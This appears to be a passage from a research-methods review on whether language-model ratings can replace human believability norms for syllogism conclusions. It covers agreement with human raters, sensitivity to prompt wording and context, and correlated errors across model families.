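The average kappa between people was 0.529, and GPT-5.1 with a high level of reasoning passed with a kappa of 0.530 with the people. The only other configuration to pass was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning. Sonnet narrowly failed with reasoning, but the drop in kappa from 0.528 to 0.521 is too small to show that reasoning made it worse. GPT-5.1 without reasoning failed more clearly, as did a smaller OpenAI model and three Qwen3 models.

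More models passed when the researchers used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring category. Of the five models tested with reasoning, only the smallest (4 billion parameters) failed. Models thus reproduced the order of the sentences more easily than the exact categories.

Both people and models had the most trouble near the boundary. The table shows GPT-5.1's results with reasoning. The last two columns give agreement on whether a sentence was plausible at all, using another measure that corrects for chance.

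| Intended category | Average human rating (1 = clearly plausible, 4 = clearly implausible) | Correct category | Agreement between people | Agreement between GPT-5.1 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly plausible | 1.21 | 28 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Somewhat plausible | 1.89 | 9 of 30 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Somewhat implausible | 2.58 | 17 of 30 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Clearly implausible | 3.86 | 28 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

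Baghel and colleagues emphasise that the best configuration matched the human majority on 17 of the 30 somewhat implausible sentences (57%). GPT-5.1 did even worse on the somewhat plausible sentences, though when it disagreed with the human majority, it was nearly always off by one category.

The 57% is a better result than it seems, because people disagreed with one another more about the somewhat implausible sentences than about any others, and GPT-5.1 agreed with them slightly better than they agreed among themselves. Many of these sentences may have no settled answer. But all 11 configurations got the same five of the 30 wrong, so the models also share some errors. A majority vote among the six better configurations was right only 48% of the time, worse than GPT-5.1 alone, because voting helps only when the configurations make different mistakes.

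*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in studies where models and people labelled texts. Models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about, and the models disagreed more with each other on those texts too. Researchers can therefore expect a model's ratings to be least reliable as a guide to human opinion on boundary items.

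The agreement in *STRIVE* also depended on an elaborate prompt, which required the model to make the best case for moving each sentence one category up and one category down before deciding whether the intended category was right. A simple request for a rating might produce lower agreement.

With this prompt, Qwen3-30B put 77 of the 120 sentences in the right category without reasoning and 80 with it. When the researchers ranked each set of four by the same model's log-probabilities, they got 49 right. The best log-probability method described the scene first and then scored the words that completed "This person is a". It got 58 right, fewer than any model that answered the prompt, including the smallest. This is further evidence that asking a model can work better than scoring sentences, at least with a careful prompt.

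Passing the test on one task doesn't mean a model will pass on another. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduced a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item, and applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test, so it would be practical for a researcher to run it on a new set of conclusions.

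### High correlations from easy items

Metaphors such as "Lawyers are sharks" are harder to rate than literal sentences because the words don't have their usual meanings. Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT replace human raters?*, gave three OpenAI models nearly the same instructions that people had received for rating 687 English and Italian metaphors. The models' comprehensibility ratings for the English metaphors correlated with the human ratings at 0.69 to 0.79. Their familiarity ratings correlated at 0.50 to 0.64 in English and 0.20 to 0.65 in Italian. The largest model, GPT-4o, had the highest correlation in Italian.

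On literal and nonsensical English sentences, every model's comprehensibility ratings had a correlation above 0.96 with human ratings. A correlation this high is easy to reach when half the items make sense and half don't, because a model only has to tell the two groups apart.

The same is true of conclusions chosen to be obviously true or false. In the Argentine study of group reasoning, believable conclusions had an average rating of 5.97 and unbelievable ones 1.7. If the two sets were the same size and the conclusions' average ratings within each set had a standard deviation of half a point, a score with one value for believable conclusions and another for unbelievable ones would correlate with the human averages at 0.97. That score would contain no information about which of two believable conclusions people believe more.

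The closest match between model and human ratings of statements that resemble the conclusions of syllogisms comes from Abassy and colleagues. They asked 12 models how likely a member of one category is to belong to another, for the 20 true and reversed category statements in their set. The models' average answers correlated with the human averages at 0.98. The models agreed closely with one another, at 0.92 on average.

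Agreement among the models fell to 0.57 on 150 category statements taken from ordinary text, which included negations such as "Raspberries are not bushes" and technical claims such as "Rabbits are hind gut fermenters". No human ratings exist for these statements, so nobody knows how well the models would match people on them, but the models can't all match people closely when they differ so much from one another.

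### Checking norms before using them

Conde and colleagues advise checking the method against human data before publishing model norms. They recommend using new human ratings, because a model may have seen published norms during training and could reproduce them without being able to rate other items. In the metaphor study, 364 of the 687 items were not online before the models' training data ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the results.

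The human ratings must be reliable. Conde and colleagues suggest starting with 12 raters and adding more if the reliability is below 0.8. If 12 raters give a reliability of 0.6, reaching 0.8 takes 0.8 × (1 − 0.6)/(0.6 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 2.67 times as many, which is 32 raters. The guide's worked example gives about 20, apparently because of an arithmetic error. At a reliability of 0.8, even a perfect model would correlate with the human averages at only about 0.89.

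Researchers can also check whether a model's ratings predict the same outcomes as human ratings. Mangiaterra and colleagues reanalysed data on how quickly people decided whether metaphors made sense, replacing the human familiarity ratings with ratings from language models. GPT-4o's ratings predicted response times almost as well as the human ones, while GPT-3.5's had no significant effect. In a similar test using ratings of how easily a metaphor evokes a mental image, the human ratings predicted a brain response to the metaphors, but none of the models' ratings did.

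The equivalent check for believability norms would test how well the model's ratings of conclusions predict how often people accept arguments for them. If the model's ratings predicted this as well as human ratings did, small differences between the two sets of ratings would matter little.

### Errors of level

People in the metaphor study often gave familiar metaphors top ratings, but the models rated them lower, as though a metaphor couldn't be as acceptable as a literal sentence. The models' errors grew as the human ratings rose, most steeply for GPT-3.5. Such ratings can still follow roughly the same order as the human ratings, so a correlation between the two may not reveal these errors.

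A researcher can correct a model's ratings if they are consistently too high, too low or too close together. Amouyal and colleagues fitted a straight line that converts model ratings into human ones. They tried fitting it to human ratings from their other sets, and also to human ratings for a small part of the new set (a tenth of the sentences or 15, whichever was more). Three of their four sets had similar lines, which suggests that a correction can sometimes work on new material. But a line changes equal ratings by the same amount, so if a model rates familiar metaphors too low and literal sentences correctly, the line can't correct the metaphors without distorting the ratings of the literal sentences.

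The wording of the question can also shift the level of the ratings. When Abassy and colleagues asked models whether statements were acceptable, the models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had judged accurate. For example, "Humans are over three years old" is true of nearly everyone but is an odd thing to say about humans in general. A researcher who compares human truth ratings with model acceptability ratings could mistake this difference between the questions for a difference in belief.

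The absolute level of the ratings matters in tests of belief bias because people may rate false conclusions closer to the midpoint of the scale than true ones, as they did with the 1983 materials. If a model rated such false conclusions 2 where people rated them 3, researchers relying on its ratings could miss this flaw in the materials, even if the ratings correlated perfectly with the human ones.

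### One model is not a crowd

Amouyal and colleagues found that twenty ratings from one model vary much less than twenty ratings from different people, even at a high temperature of 1.5. They suggest that each model answer may already resemble an average of several human ratings, because the model learned from text by many authors. An average of *N* independent ratings has 1/*N* of the variance of a single rating. If ratings of a sentence have a standard deviation of 1.5 for people and 0.5 for the model, each model answer would vary as much as an average of nine human ratings (2.25/0.25 = 9).

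But this calculation depends on the temperature. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) also found that model ratings varied less than human ones, and even less at a temperature of zero. Lowering the temperature would therefore increase the apparent number of people behind each answer without changing what the model knows. The paper notes that its human raters had different backgrounds, while the model ratings came from prompting one model many times. Repeated sampling shows how consistent that model is but gives little information about how much people disagree.

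Some researchers try to reproduce human disagreement by telling a model whom to imitate. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used data from 341 people who had rated how strongly they believed statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The researchers gave 12 open models each person's demographic details and personality scores, and asked the models to rate the same statements as that person would.

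The distribution of ratings differed significantly from the human one for ten of the 12 models. The human ratings averaged 2.25. The six models without reasoning averaged 2.55, and the six with reasoning averaged 1.45. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 came close to the human ratings in average (2.21) and standard deviation (1.22, against 1.25 for people).

A model can match the distribution of human ratings without predicting how each person rated the claims. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.31 with those of the people it was imitating. Predicting one person's answers is harder than predicting an average, because individual ratings are noisy and a few facts about someone's background reveal only a little about what they think of a particular claim.

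### When a mismatch is information

Proma and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models disagreed with the statements so often because two thirds of the statements were false, and these models may have been better at recognising that. If so, recognising false statements made the models less accurate about what people believe.

A difference between a model's ratings and human norms is an error if the ratings are meant to stand in for people's, but not if they are meant to describe the model. Suppose people rate a false claim about immigration 2.5 out of 4 on average and a model rates it 0.5. The model's rating would mislead a researcher choosing conclusions to show human participants, but it is the right rating to use when testing that model for belief bias.

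The ratings from this experiment don't directly measure what each model itself believes, because the prompt asked it to answer as somebody else. A model playing a participant who opposes immigration might give a high rating to a claim it would reject when asked plainly. A prompt meant to measure the model's own beliefs should leave out the description of a person.

A low rating can also reflect measurement error, such as a misread negation or a tendency to choose low numbers, rather than a difference in belief. Human norms can help researchers find these errors. If a model gives "Dogs are mammals" the lowest rating, the problem is more likely to be the prompt than the model's knowledge of dogs. For a disputed claim, human ratings can't show whether the model's rating is an error, so the researcher has to check it against the model's other behaviour.

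## Whether repeated measurements agree

When two measurements of the same conclusion give different scores, the difference may come from random sampling, the wording of the question, the response format or the other text in the model's context, and each cause needs a different remedy.

In psychology, test-retest reliability is the agreement between two runs of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test with different wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies both ideas to language models.

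### Asking the same question again

Repeated runs can agree closely if the researcher controls the settings. Mangiaterra and colleagues collected their metaphor ratings in two separate sessions. With direct access to the models, they could set the temperature to zero and average the three most probable ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The two sets of ratings then correlated above 0.90. Through the ChatGPT website, the correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.91, probably in large part because the researchers could neither set the temperature nor average the ratings this way.

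Retesting is still necessary at a temperature of zero. The *validity-guided workflow* points out that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change an answer, and that companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. Researchers should therefore request an exact version of the model where the company allows it.

Perfect agreement between runs can also be misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a model that always returns the same score for a given prompt. Its test-retest reliability is 1.000, even if a slightly different prompt would produce a very different score.

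### Changing the prompt

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, measured both kinds of variation in stated probabilities. They gave models short descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a condition such as heart disease or diabetes. They used four medical tasks with 200 cases each and repeated each case five times. In a second prompt, they told the model that its answer would be scored by its squared error, a rule that rewards honest probabilities, and then asked the same question.

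| Model | Standard deviation within the first prompt | Typical difference between the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The slightly higher average between prompts doesn't by itself show that the second prompt added variation, because two independent replies to the same prompt, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, would differ by about 0.10 × √2, or 0.14. The table therefore gives no sign that wording affected GPT-5 or DeepSeek R1. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the difference between prompts is even smaller than the standard deviation within one, which shouldn't happen with independent replies, so the two columns may not be fully comparable.

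Llama 4 Scout is a clear exception. On the diabetes task, its answers to the first prompt had a standard deviation of only 0.04, but switching to the second prompt typically changed them by 0.25. Repeating only the first prompt would have made the measurement look precise even though it depended heavily on the prompt.

Yamin and colleagues also asked each model for a diagnosis in a separate conversation. If a stated probability contained everything the model had inferred about a patient, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. Adding Llama's diagnoses reduced the squared error of these predictions by 15% on average, compared with 5% to 6% for the other models. Llama's stated probabilities, which were also the most sensitive to the prompt, therefore left out the most information reflected in its diagnoses.

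### Stable averages, unstable answers

Rewording questions can change many of a model's individual answers without changing its average score. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and gave them to 13 models with random sampling turned off. To make sure the paraphrases kept the same meaning, they ran two automatic checks and had people review about 1,250 pairs of questions. The reviewers judged that 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the test, asked exactly the same thing.

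Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. Qwen3 1.7B reached 23% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, yet its accuracy stayed at 16.9% because equal numbers of answers became correct and incorrect.

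On the factual tests, the researchers also counted "not attempted" as a result, so some of these mismatches involved a missing answer rather than a change between right and wrong. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 22% on SimpleQA, the other factual test, but got only about 1% of the questions right, so nearly all of those mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent, but still not fully consistent. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 9% on TruthfulQA, and its result changed with the wording on 21% of the questions.

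Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found similar instability in 34 models. They wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, and 15% to 30% of the questions received more than one answer. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, which is enough for choosing a model. Believability norms, however, consist of scores for individual statements, and the instability occurs at the level of individual items.

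These mismatch rates may overstate the problem for norms. Both studies reworded the question, but someone collecting norms can keep the conclusion as it appears in the argument and vary only the request around it. Lunardi and colleagues noticed no change in the answers when they reworded their instructions, though they didn't test this systematically.

Other studies found less agreement when the prompt changed. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that after a prompt change that preserved the meaning of questionnaire items, Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent responses to only 28% of the items on a racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19% on a sexism questionnaire. In Kauf and colleagues' experiment, a tuned model's accuracy ranged from chance to 0.84 depending on how the prompt asked about plausibility.

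### One conclusion under five wordings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The researcher asks for a number from 0 to 100 in five ways:

- A: "How likely is this statement to be true?"
- B: "What is the chance that this statement is true?"
- C: "What is the probability that this statement is correct?"
- D: "How probable is it that this statement is true?"
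- E: "Give the probability that the following statement is true."

The scores are 38, 56, 48, 64 and 54, each an average of ten replies. With a cut-off of 50, the conclusion counts as unbelievable under wordings A and C and believable under the other three.

These five scores alone can't show whether wording A lowers the score for every conclusion or only for this one. To find out, the researcher has to test other conclusions with the same wordings. All the numbers here are invented.

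| Conclusion | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 88 | 86 | 90 | 88 | 98 | 90 |
| Some nutritional things are not vitamin tablets | 82 | 82 | 88 | 86 | 92 | 86 |
| Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | 38 | 56 | 48 | 64 | 54 | 52 |
| Some cigarettes are not addictive | 28 | 28 | 34 | 30 | 40 | 32 |
| Mean | 59 | 63 | 65 | 67 | 71 | 65 |

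Wording A gives scores 6 points below the overall mean of 65. If that were its only effect, the conclusion about vitamin tablets would score 52 − 6 = 46 under A. Its actual score is 38, which is 8 points lower. That difference comes from this combination of conclusion and wording, or from random sampling. Every cell in the table has such a remainder.

The researcher can now estimate how much each source contributes to the variance:

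- **Remainders:** The squares of the 20 remainders add up to 320. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 12 gives a variance of 26.7.
- **Wordings:** The five column means have a variance of 20. Each is an average over four conclusions, so 26.7/4 = 6.7 of this comes from the remainders. That leaves 13.3 for the wordings themselves.
- **Conclusions:** The four row means have a variance of 774.7. Subtracting 26.7/5 = 5.3 leaves 769.3.

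Differences between the conclusions account for 95% of the total variance, wordings for 2% and remainders for 3%. Any of the five wordings would therefore separate the clearly believable conclusions from the clearly unbelievable one. But wording can still change the label of a statement near the cut-off, as it does for vitamin tablets.

### Why more wordings help more than more samples

The remainders reflect both random sampling and differences in how much each wording affects each conclusion. If a single reply has a standard deviation of 10 points, about what Yamin and colleagues found, its variance is 100. Each score in the table averages ten replies, so sampling would contribute 100/10 = 10 to the remainder variance of 26.7. The other 16.7 would come from wordings affecting some conclusions more than others.

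When a researcher averages over *V* wordings with *R* replies to each, the error variance of one conclusion's score is

(wording variance + combination variance)/*V* + sampling variance/(*V* × *R*)

Here the first two variances add up to 13.3 + 16.7 = 30. The researcher could spend 50 replies in several ways:

| Design | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 50 replies | 30 + 2 = 32 | 5.7 points |
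| 5 wordings, 10 replies each | 6 + 2 = 8 | 2.8 points |
| 50 wordings, 1 reply each | 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 | 1.6 points |

A single wording would leave a typical error of 5.5 points even with unlimited replies. Log-probabilities have no sampling variance, but they are still subject to error from the wording.

The typical error is an average over conclusions, and the score for vitamin tablets is less reliable than most. The five wordings of that conclusion have scores with a standard deviation of 9.7. Their mean of 52 therefore has a standard error of 9.7/√5, or 4.3, so the true value could be on either side of 50. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 94 wordings, so it would be easier to leave this conclusion out of the experiment.

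The formula above adapts one in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) that gives the error in the average score of a whole set of items. Messing requires the different wordings to keep the task, answer format and amount of reasoning the same. Otherwise, the wordings may measure different things, and averaging them would hide the difference.

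In Messing's data, the wording of the prompt had little effect on the overall average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. The prompt and its interactions with other factors together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. When several models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance.

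But these percentages describe an average over many items, so errors on individual items largely cancel out. In the safety data, random variation between repeated runs was large for individual items, yet it contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the overall average. Norms have to be accurate for each item, so researchers can't rely on errors canceling out.

Another 12.4% of the variance in the safety data came from differences in how wording affected each judging model. If a wording raises one model's scores by 6 points, subtracting 6 from another model's scores may therefore not correct for it.

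Five wordings give only a rough estimate of how much results vary with wording in general. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* makes the same point about its own estimate, which uses three. A rough estimate is still more useful than repeating a single prompt, which doesn't show the effect of wording.

### Changing the response format

The earlier comparisons of log-probabilities with prompts mostly used sentences that describe events. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared more formats on a single task about interpreting language. The items covered seven topics, including irony, humour, deceit and metaphor. In a typical item, someone makes an ironic remark and the model chooses what the speaker meant.

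The researchers selected each model's answer in five ways:

- They let the model write freely and judged by hand whether it had given the intended interpretation.
- They computed the probability of each option's text, using several formulas.
- They listed the options with labels such as A and B, and compared the probabilities of the labels.
- They asked for a rating of each option on a five-point scale and calculated the expected rating.
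- They compared embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text, and chose the option most similar to the question.

Comparing labels worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free answers were slightly more accurate than labels, and the probability of the text also did better. For text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, the best format changed from topic to topic. The choice of format seemed to matter less for the more accurate models.

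Tsvilodub and colleagues advise against ratings because they take more computation and brought no obvious benefit, even though the researchers reported only the best of four rating scales for each model. But all four models are now old, and newer ones have rated simple category statements almost exactly as people do. The advice may no longer hold for such statements.

The study mainly compares the formats' accuracy and overall fit to human answers. The paraphrase experiments show that equal accuracy can hide many disagreements about individual items, so the formats may have disagreed more often than their accuracies suggest. A researcher collecting norms should therefore compare two formats conclusion by conclusion. If a conclusion gets a rating of 5 out of 7 but the model answers "False" in most samples, the conflict is a reason to distrust the label, and averaging the two results would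 have no clear meaning.

### Text that comes before the question

Anything earlier in a conversation can affect a model's answer. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after it takes in more text. The text could simply be background reading that isn't meant to persuade. If a researcher asks about forty conclusions in one conversation, each answer becomes part of the context for the next, so it is safer to start a new conversation for each conclusion.

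*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested how far unrelated text could change 21 open models' judgments of true statements. The statements were about where cities are, which drugs treat which conditions and what words mean. Each model classified each statement as true, false or neither, first with the statement alone and then with 100 statements about things that don't exist placed before it. Some of these came from fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and others used invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

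The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model called true on their own but not after the added text. With invented names, the median rates were 0.51 and 0.53 for cities, depending on how the researchers generated the names, and 0.49 and 0.67 for word meanings. Statements from fiction had less effect, with medians of 0.27 for cities and 0.34 for word meanings. The pattern was similar with 20 or 50 statements before the question instead of 100.

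Answers of "neither" also counted as retractions, so these rates don mean that the model came to judge half the statements false. After a hundred meaningless sentences, a model may choose "neither" because the task now seems to be about invented places. But the same statement still gets a different label, which is a problem for anyone collecting norms.

The researchers also tested a probe, a classifier trained to recognise true statements from a model's internal activity. They retrained the probe with the added statements labelled as true and reported retraction rates below 0.08, so its judgments depended little on its training labels. The models didn't read the added statements before the question in this test, so the low rates aren't evidence that internal activity hardly changes when the context does.

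Retractions were more common for statements with rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. In 12 of the 21 models, the retracted statements included borderline claims about categories, such as "A violin is a string." Syllogisms are also about categories, so anyone writing them should avoid such borderline cases.

### Beliefs in the company of other beliefs

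A model may support two statements equally when each is considered alone, yet one belief may be easier to change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile because it conflicts with that third statement.

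They define the stability of a believed statement *P* as

the number of other statements *x* for which the probability of *P* given *x* stays above a threshold ÷ the number of other statements *x*

The other statements are those the model doesn't reject, including ones it neither accepts nor rejects. If there are 200 of them and the belief's probability stays above the threshold for 176, its stability is 0.88. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers had models read sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and applied a probe to the models' internal activity. The threshold was the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classified as believed.

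They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the same three subjects as the earlier study. They averaged the stability of each model's beliefs, and the median of these averages across models was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical indications and 0.74 for word definitions. Belief strength alone typically explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject. A belief with a high believability score may therefore still change in another context.

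The researchers then checked whether stability predicted what models did in conversation. They paired statements that a model supported about equally but that differed in stability, asked the model whether each was true, and had a simulated user challenge the answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its first answer fluctuated more, on average, for the less stable statement. But only 11 of the 36 differences were clearly above zero, so stability only weakly predicts any particular model's behaviour.

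The exact stability scores depend on the method. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the statements similarly but put nearly all the scores close to 1. The scores measure stability when one statement that the model doesn't reject is added, so 0.88 doesn't mean that a belief has an 88% chance of surviving whatever comes before it. City locations were the most stable subject by this measure, yet about half of the true statements about cities lost their label after 100 statements with invented names, which is a much harsher test.

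### From the conclusion alone to the whole argument

This matters for tests of belief bias because researchers measure how believable a conclusion is on its own but test it after premises. The premises mention the same categories as the conclusion, and some are false or odd, such as "No addictive things are cheap." Neither study of belief stability used syllogisms, so we don't know how much premises change a conclusion's believability. The results suggest that the change could be large for some statements and differ between models.

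Rating the conclusion again after its premises would produce a score that mixes belief with logic, because a model that accepts the premises of a valid argument should also rate its conclusion higher.

Invalid arguments offer a better check, because their premises don't prove the conclusion. A researcher could present the premises, ask how likely the conclusion is in the real world, and compare the answer with the original norm. If "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" scores 90 alone and 85 after the premises, the norm still describes the model's judgment reasonably well. If the score falls to 45, the label "believable" no longer fits, and the model's verdict on the argument can't show how it judges arguments whose conclusions it believes.

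The comparison is imperfect because premises can provide some evidence for a conclusion without proving it. The researcher can check whether any argument would have the same effect by repeating the test with premises about an unrelated subject, such as police dogs. If those premises lower the score just as much, the likely cause is the format of the task rather than the content of the original premises about cigarettes.

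## Whether norms carry over between model sizes and families

Tests of belief bias often compare several models, and collecting separate norms for each one multiplies the work. A researcher could try reusing one model's norms for a larger version, a later release or a competitor's model, but whether this works depends on which statements the models agree about.

### Agreement that a borrowed norm needs

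Suppose three models, A, B and C, label 200 conclusions true or false. The facts determine the correct label for 160 of them, and each model gets 152 of those right. The other 40 are boundary items, such as "Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional." The numbers are invented.

| Conclusions | Number | A and B agree | A and C agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled, A right | 152 | 145 (95%) | 150 (99%) |
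| Settled, A wrong | 8 | 1 (13%) | 6 (75%) |
| Boundary items | 40 | 21 (53%) | 34 (85%) |
| All | 200 | 167 (84%) | 190 (95%) |

A and B agree on 84% of the conclusions, but mostly because both models' labels tend to match the facts. On the boundary items, A's labels predict B's about as well as chance. Even on the 160 settled conclusions, A's norms match B's answers 146 times, whereas labelling every conclusion by the facts would match 152 times. A's norms match C's answers 156 times, more often than the facts do, because A and C mostly get the same conclusions wrong.

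Two accurate models often agree even if their errors are unrelated. If they are right on shares *a* and *b* of the statements, they are expected to be both right or both wrong on *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) start from error consistency, a measure that corrects for this expected agreement as Cohen's kappa does.

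All three models are right on 95% of the settled conclusions, so the expected agreement is 0.905. A and B agree on 0.9125 of them, so their error consistency is (0.9125 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.08. A and C agree on 0.975, so their error consistency is 0.74.

Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities, because labels can mislead when a probability is near 0.5. Two models that assign probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 to "true" get opposite labels, even though they differ far less than two models at 0.51 and 0.99, which get the same label.

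### Do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

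Shared errors make it possible to borrow a norm from one model and use it for another. Many of these studies treat shared errors as a danger, because a second model can't catch mistakes that it also makes.

Two models that both get a true-or-false statement wrong necessarily give the same answer, so the comparison should instead count how often they get the same statements wrong. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. If their errors were unrelated, they would have to be wrong about half the time to reach that total, which is no better than guessing.

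Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can attract models that have little else in common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for this effect in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which covers 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer.

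A modest amount of excess agreement remained. Tieman and Markou used a compression program to measure how similar the character sequences in each pair of models' ordinary writing were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. When they sorted the pairs by similarity of meaning instead, excess agreement was almost the same for similar and dissimilar pairs. A researcher therefore can't pick a stand-in just because its answers to ordinary questions have similar content.

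The answer format can also create false agreement. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended on one small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

### Family or capability

The evidence is mixed on whether the best stand-in for a model is another from the same family. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. In the smaller set, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Their regression implies that two models from different companies would agree on about 52% of the questions they both got wrong if both were one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and on about 74% if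 both were one above.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so similarities between models from the same developer can't explain the trend.

Later studies disagree about whether models from the same family make more similar errors. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that read both images and text, and measured the correlation between which questions each model in a pair got right. The correlation averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models for rough numerical estimates, found no distinguishable effect of family. The errors of any two models correlated at about 0.65 after the researchers reduced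 the influence of extreme values.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, estimates of one model's error would still typically be off by 64% as much when based on another model's error as when made without it.

Correlated errors also limit how much a researcher can learn by asking several models whether a conclusion is true. If the errors of *n* models correlate at *r*, the models provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models used as judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. By the same formula, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to only 1.2.

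### Statements without a right answer

True boundary items have no right answer, so studies of errors provide little evidence about whether models agree on them. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, studied another task without right answers. They asked 18 models to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, and compared the top fifth of each model's ranking with those of the other models. They subtracted the overlap expected from sentence position and length alone.

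| Pair | Remaining overlap |
|---|---|
| Two human readers | 0.040 |
| Two small models | 0.041 |
| Two models from 2024 | 0.056 |
| Two frontier models | 0.164 |
| Two models from 2026 | 0.178 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of itself | 0.272 |

When choosing important sentences, GPT-5.4 agreed with another company's model about three quarters as much as it agreed with itself. Small models barely agreed with one another, so norms from one would be a poor guide to another. But this task depends more on taste than belief, and strong models might agree more or less about doubtful claims.

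*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found a similar effect of size. OLMo 2 32B and 11 other models judged which of two replies to a hateful post was more coherent. OLMo's chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.72 with large models, 0.48 with medium ones and 0.44 with small ones. It agreed most with Llama 3.3 70B, which is from a different family. When the models rated replies one at a time, OLMo's agreement with the others averaged only 0.12, partly because many models gave every reply the same score. Low agreement between two models' ratings may therefore occur because both use only part of the scale.

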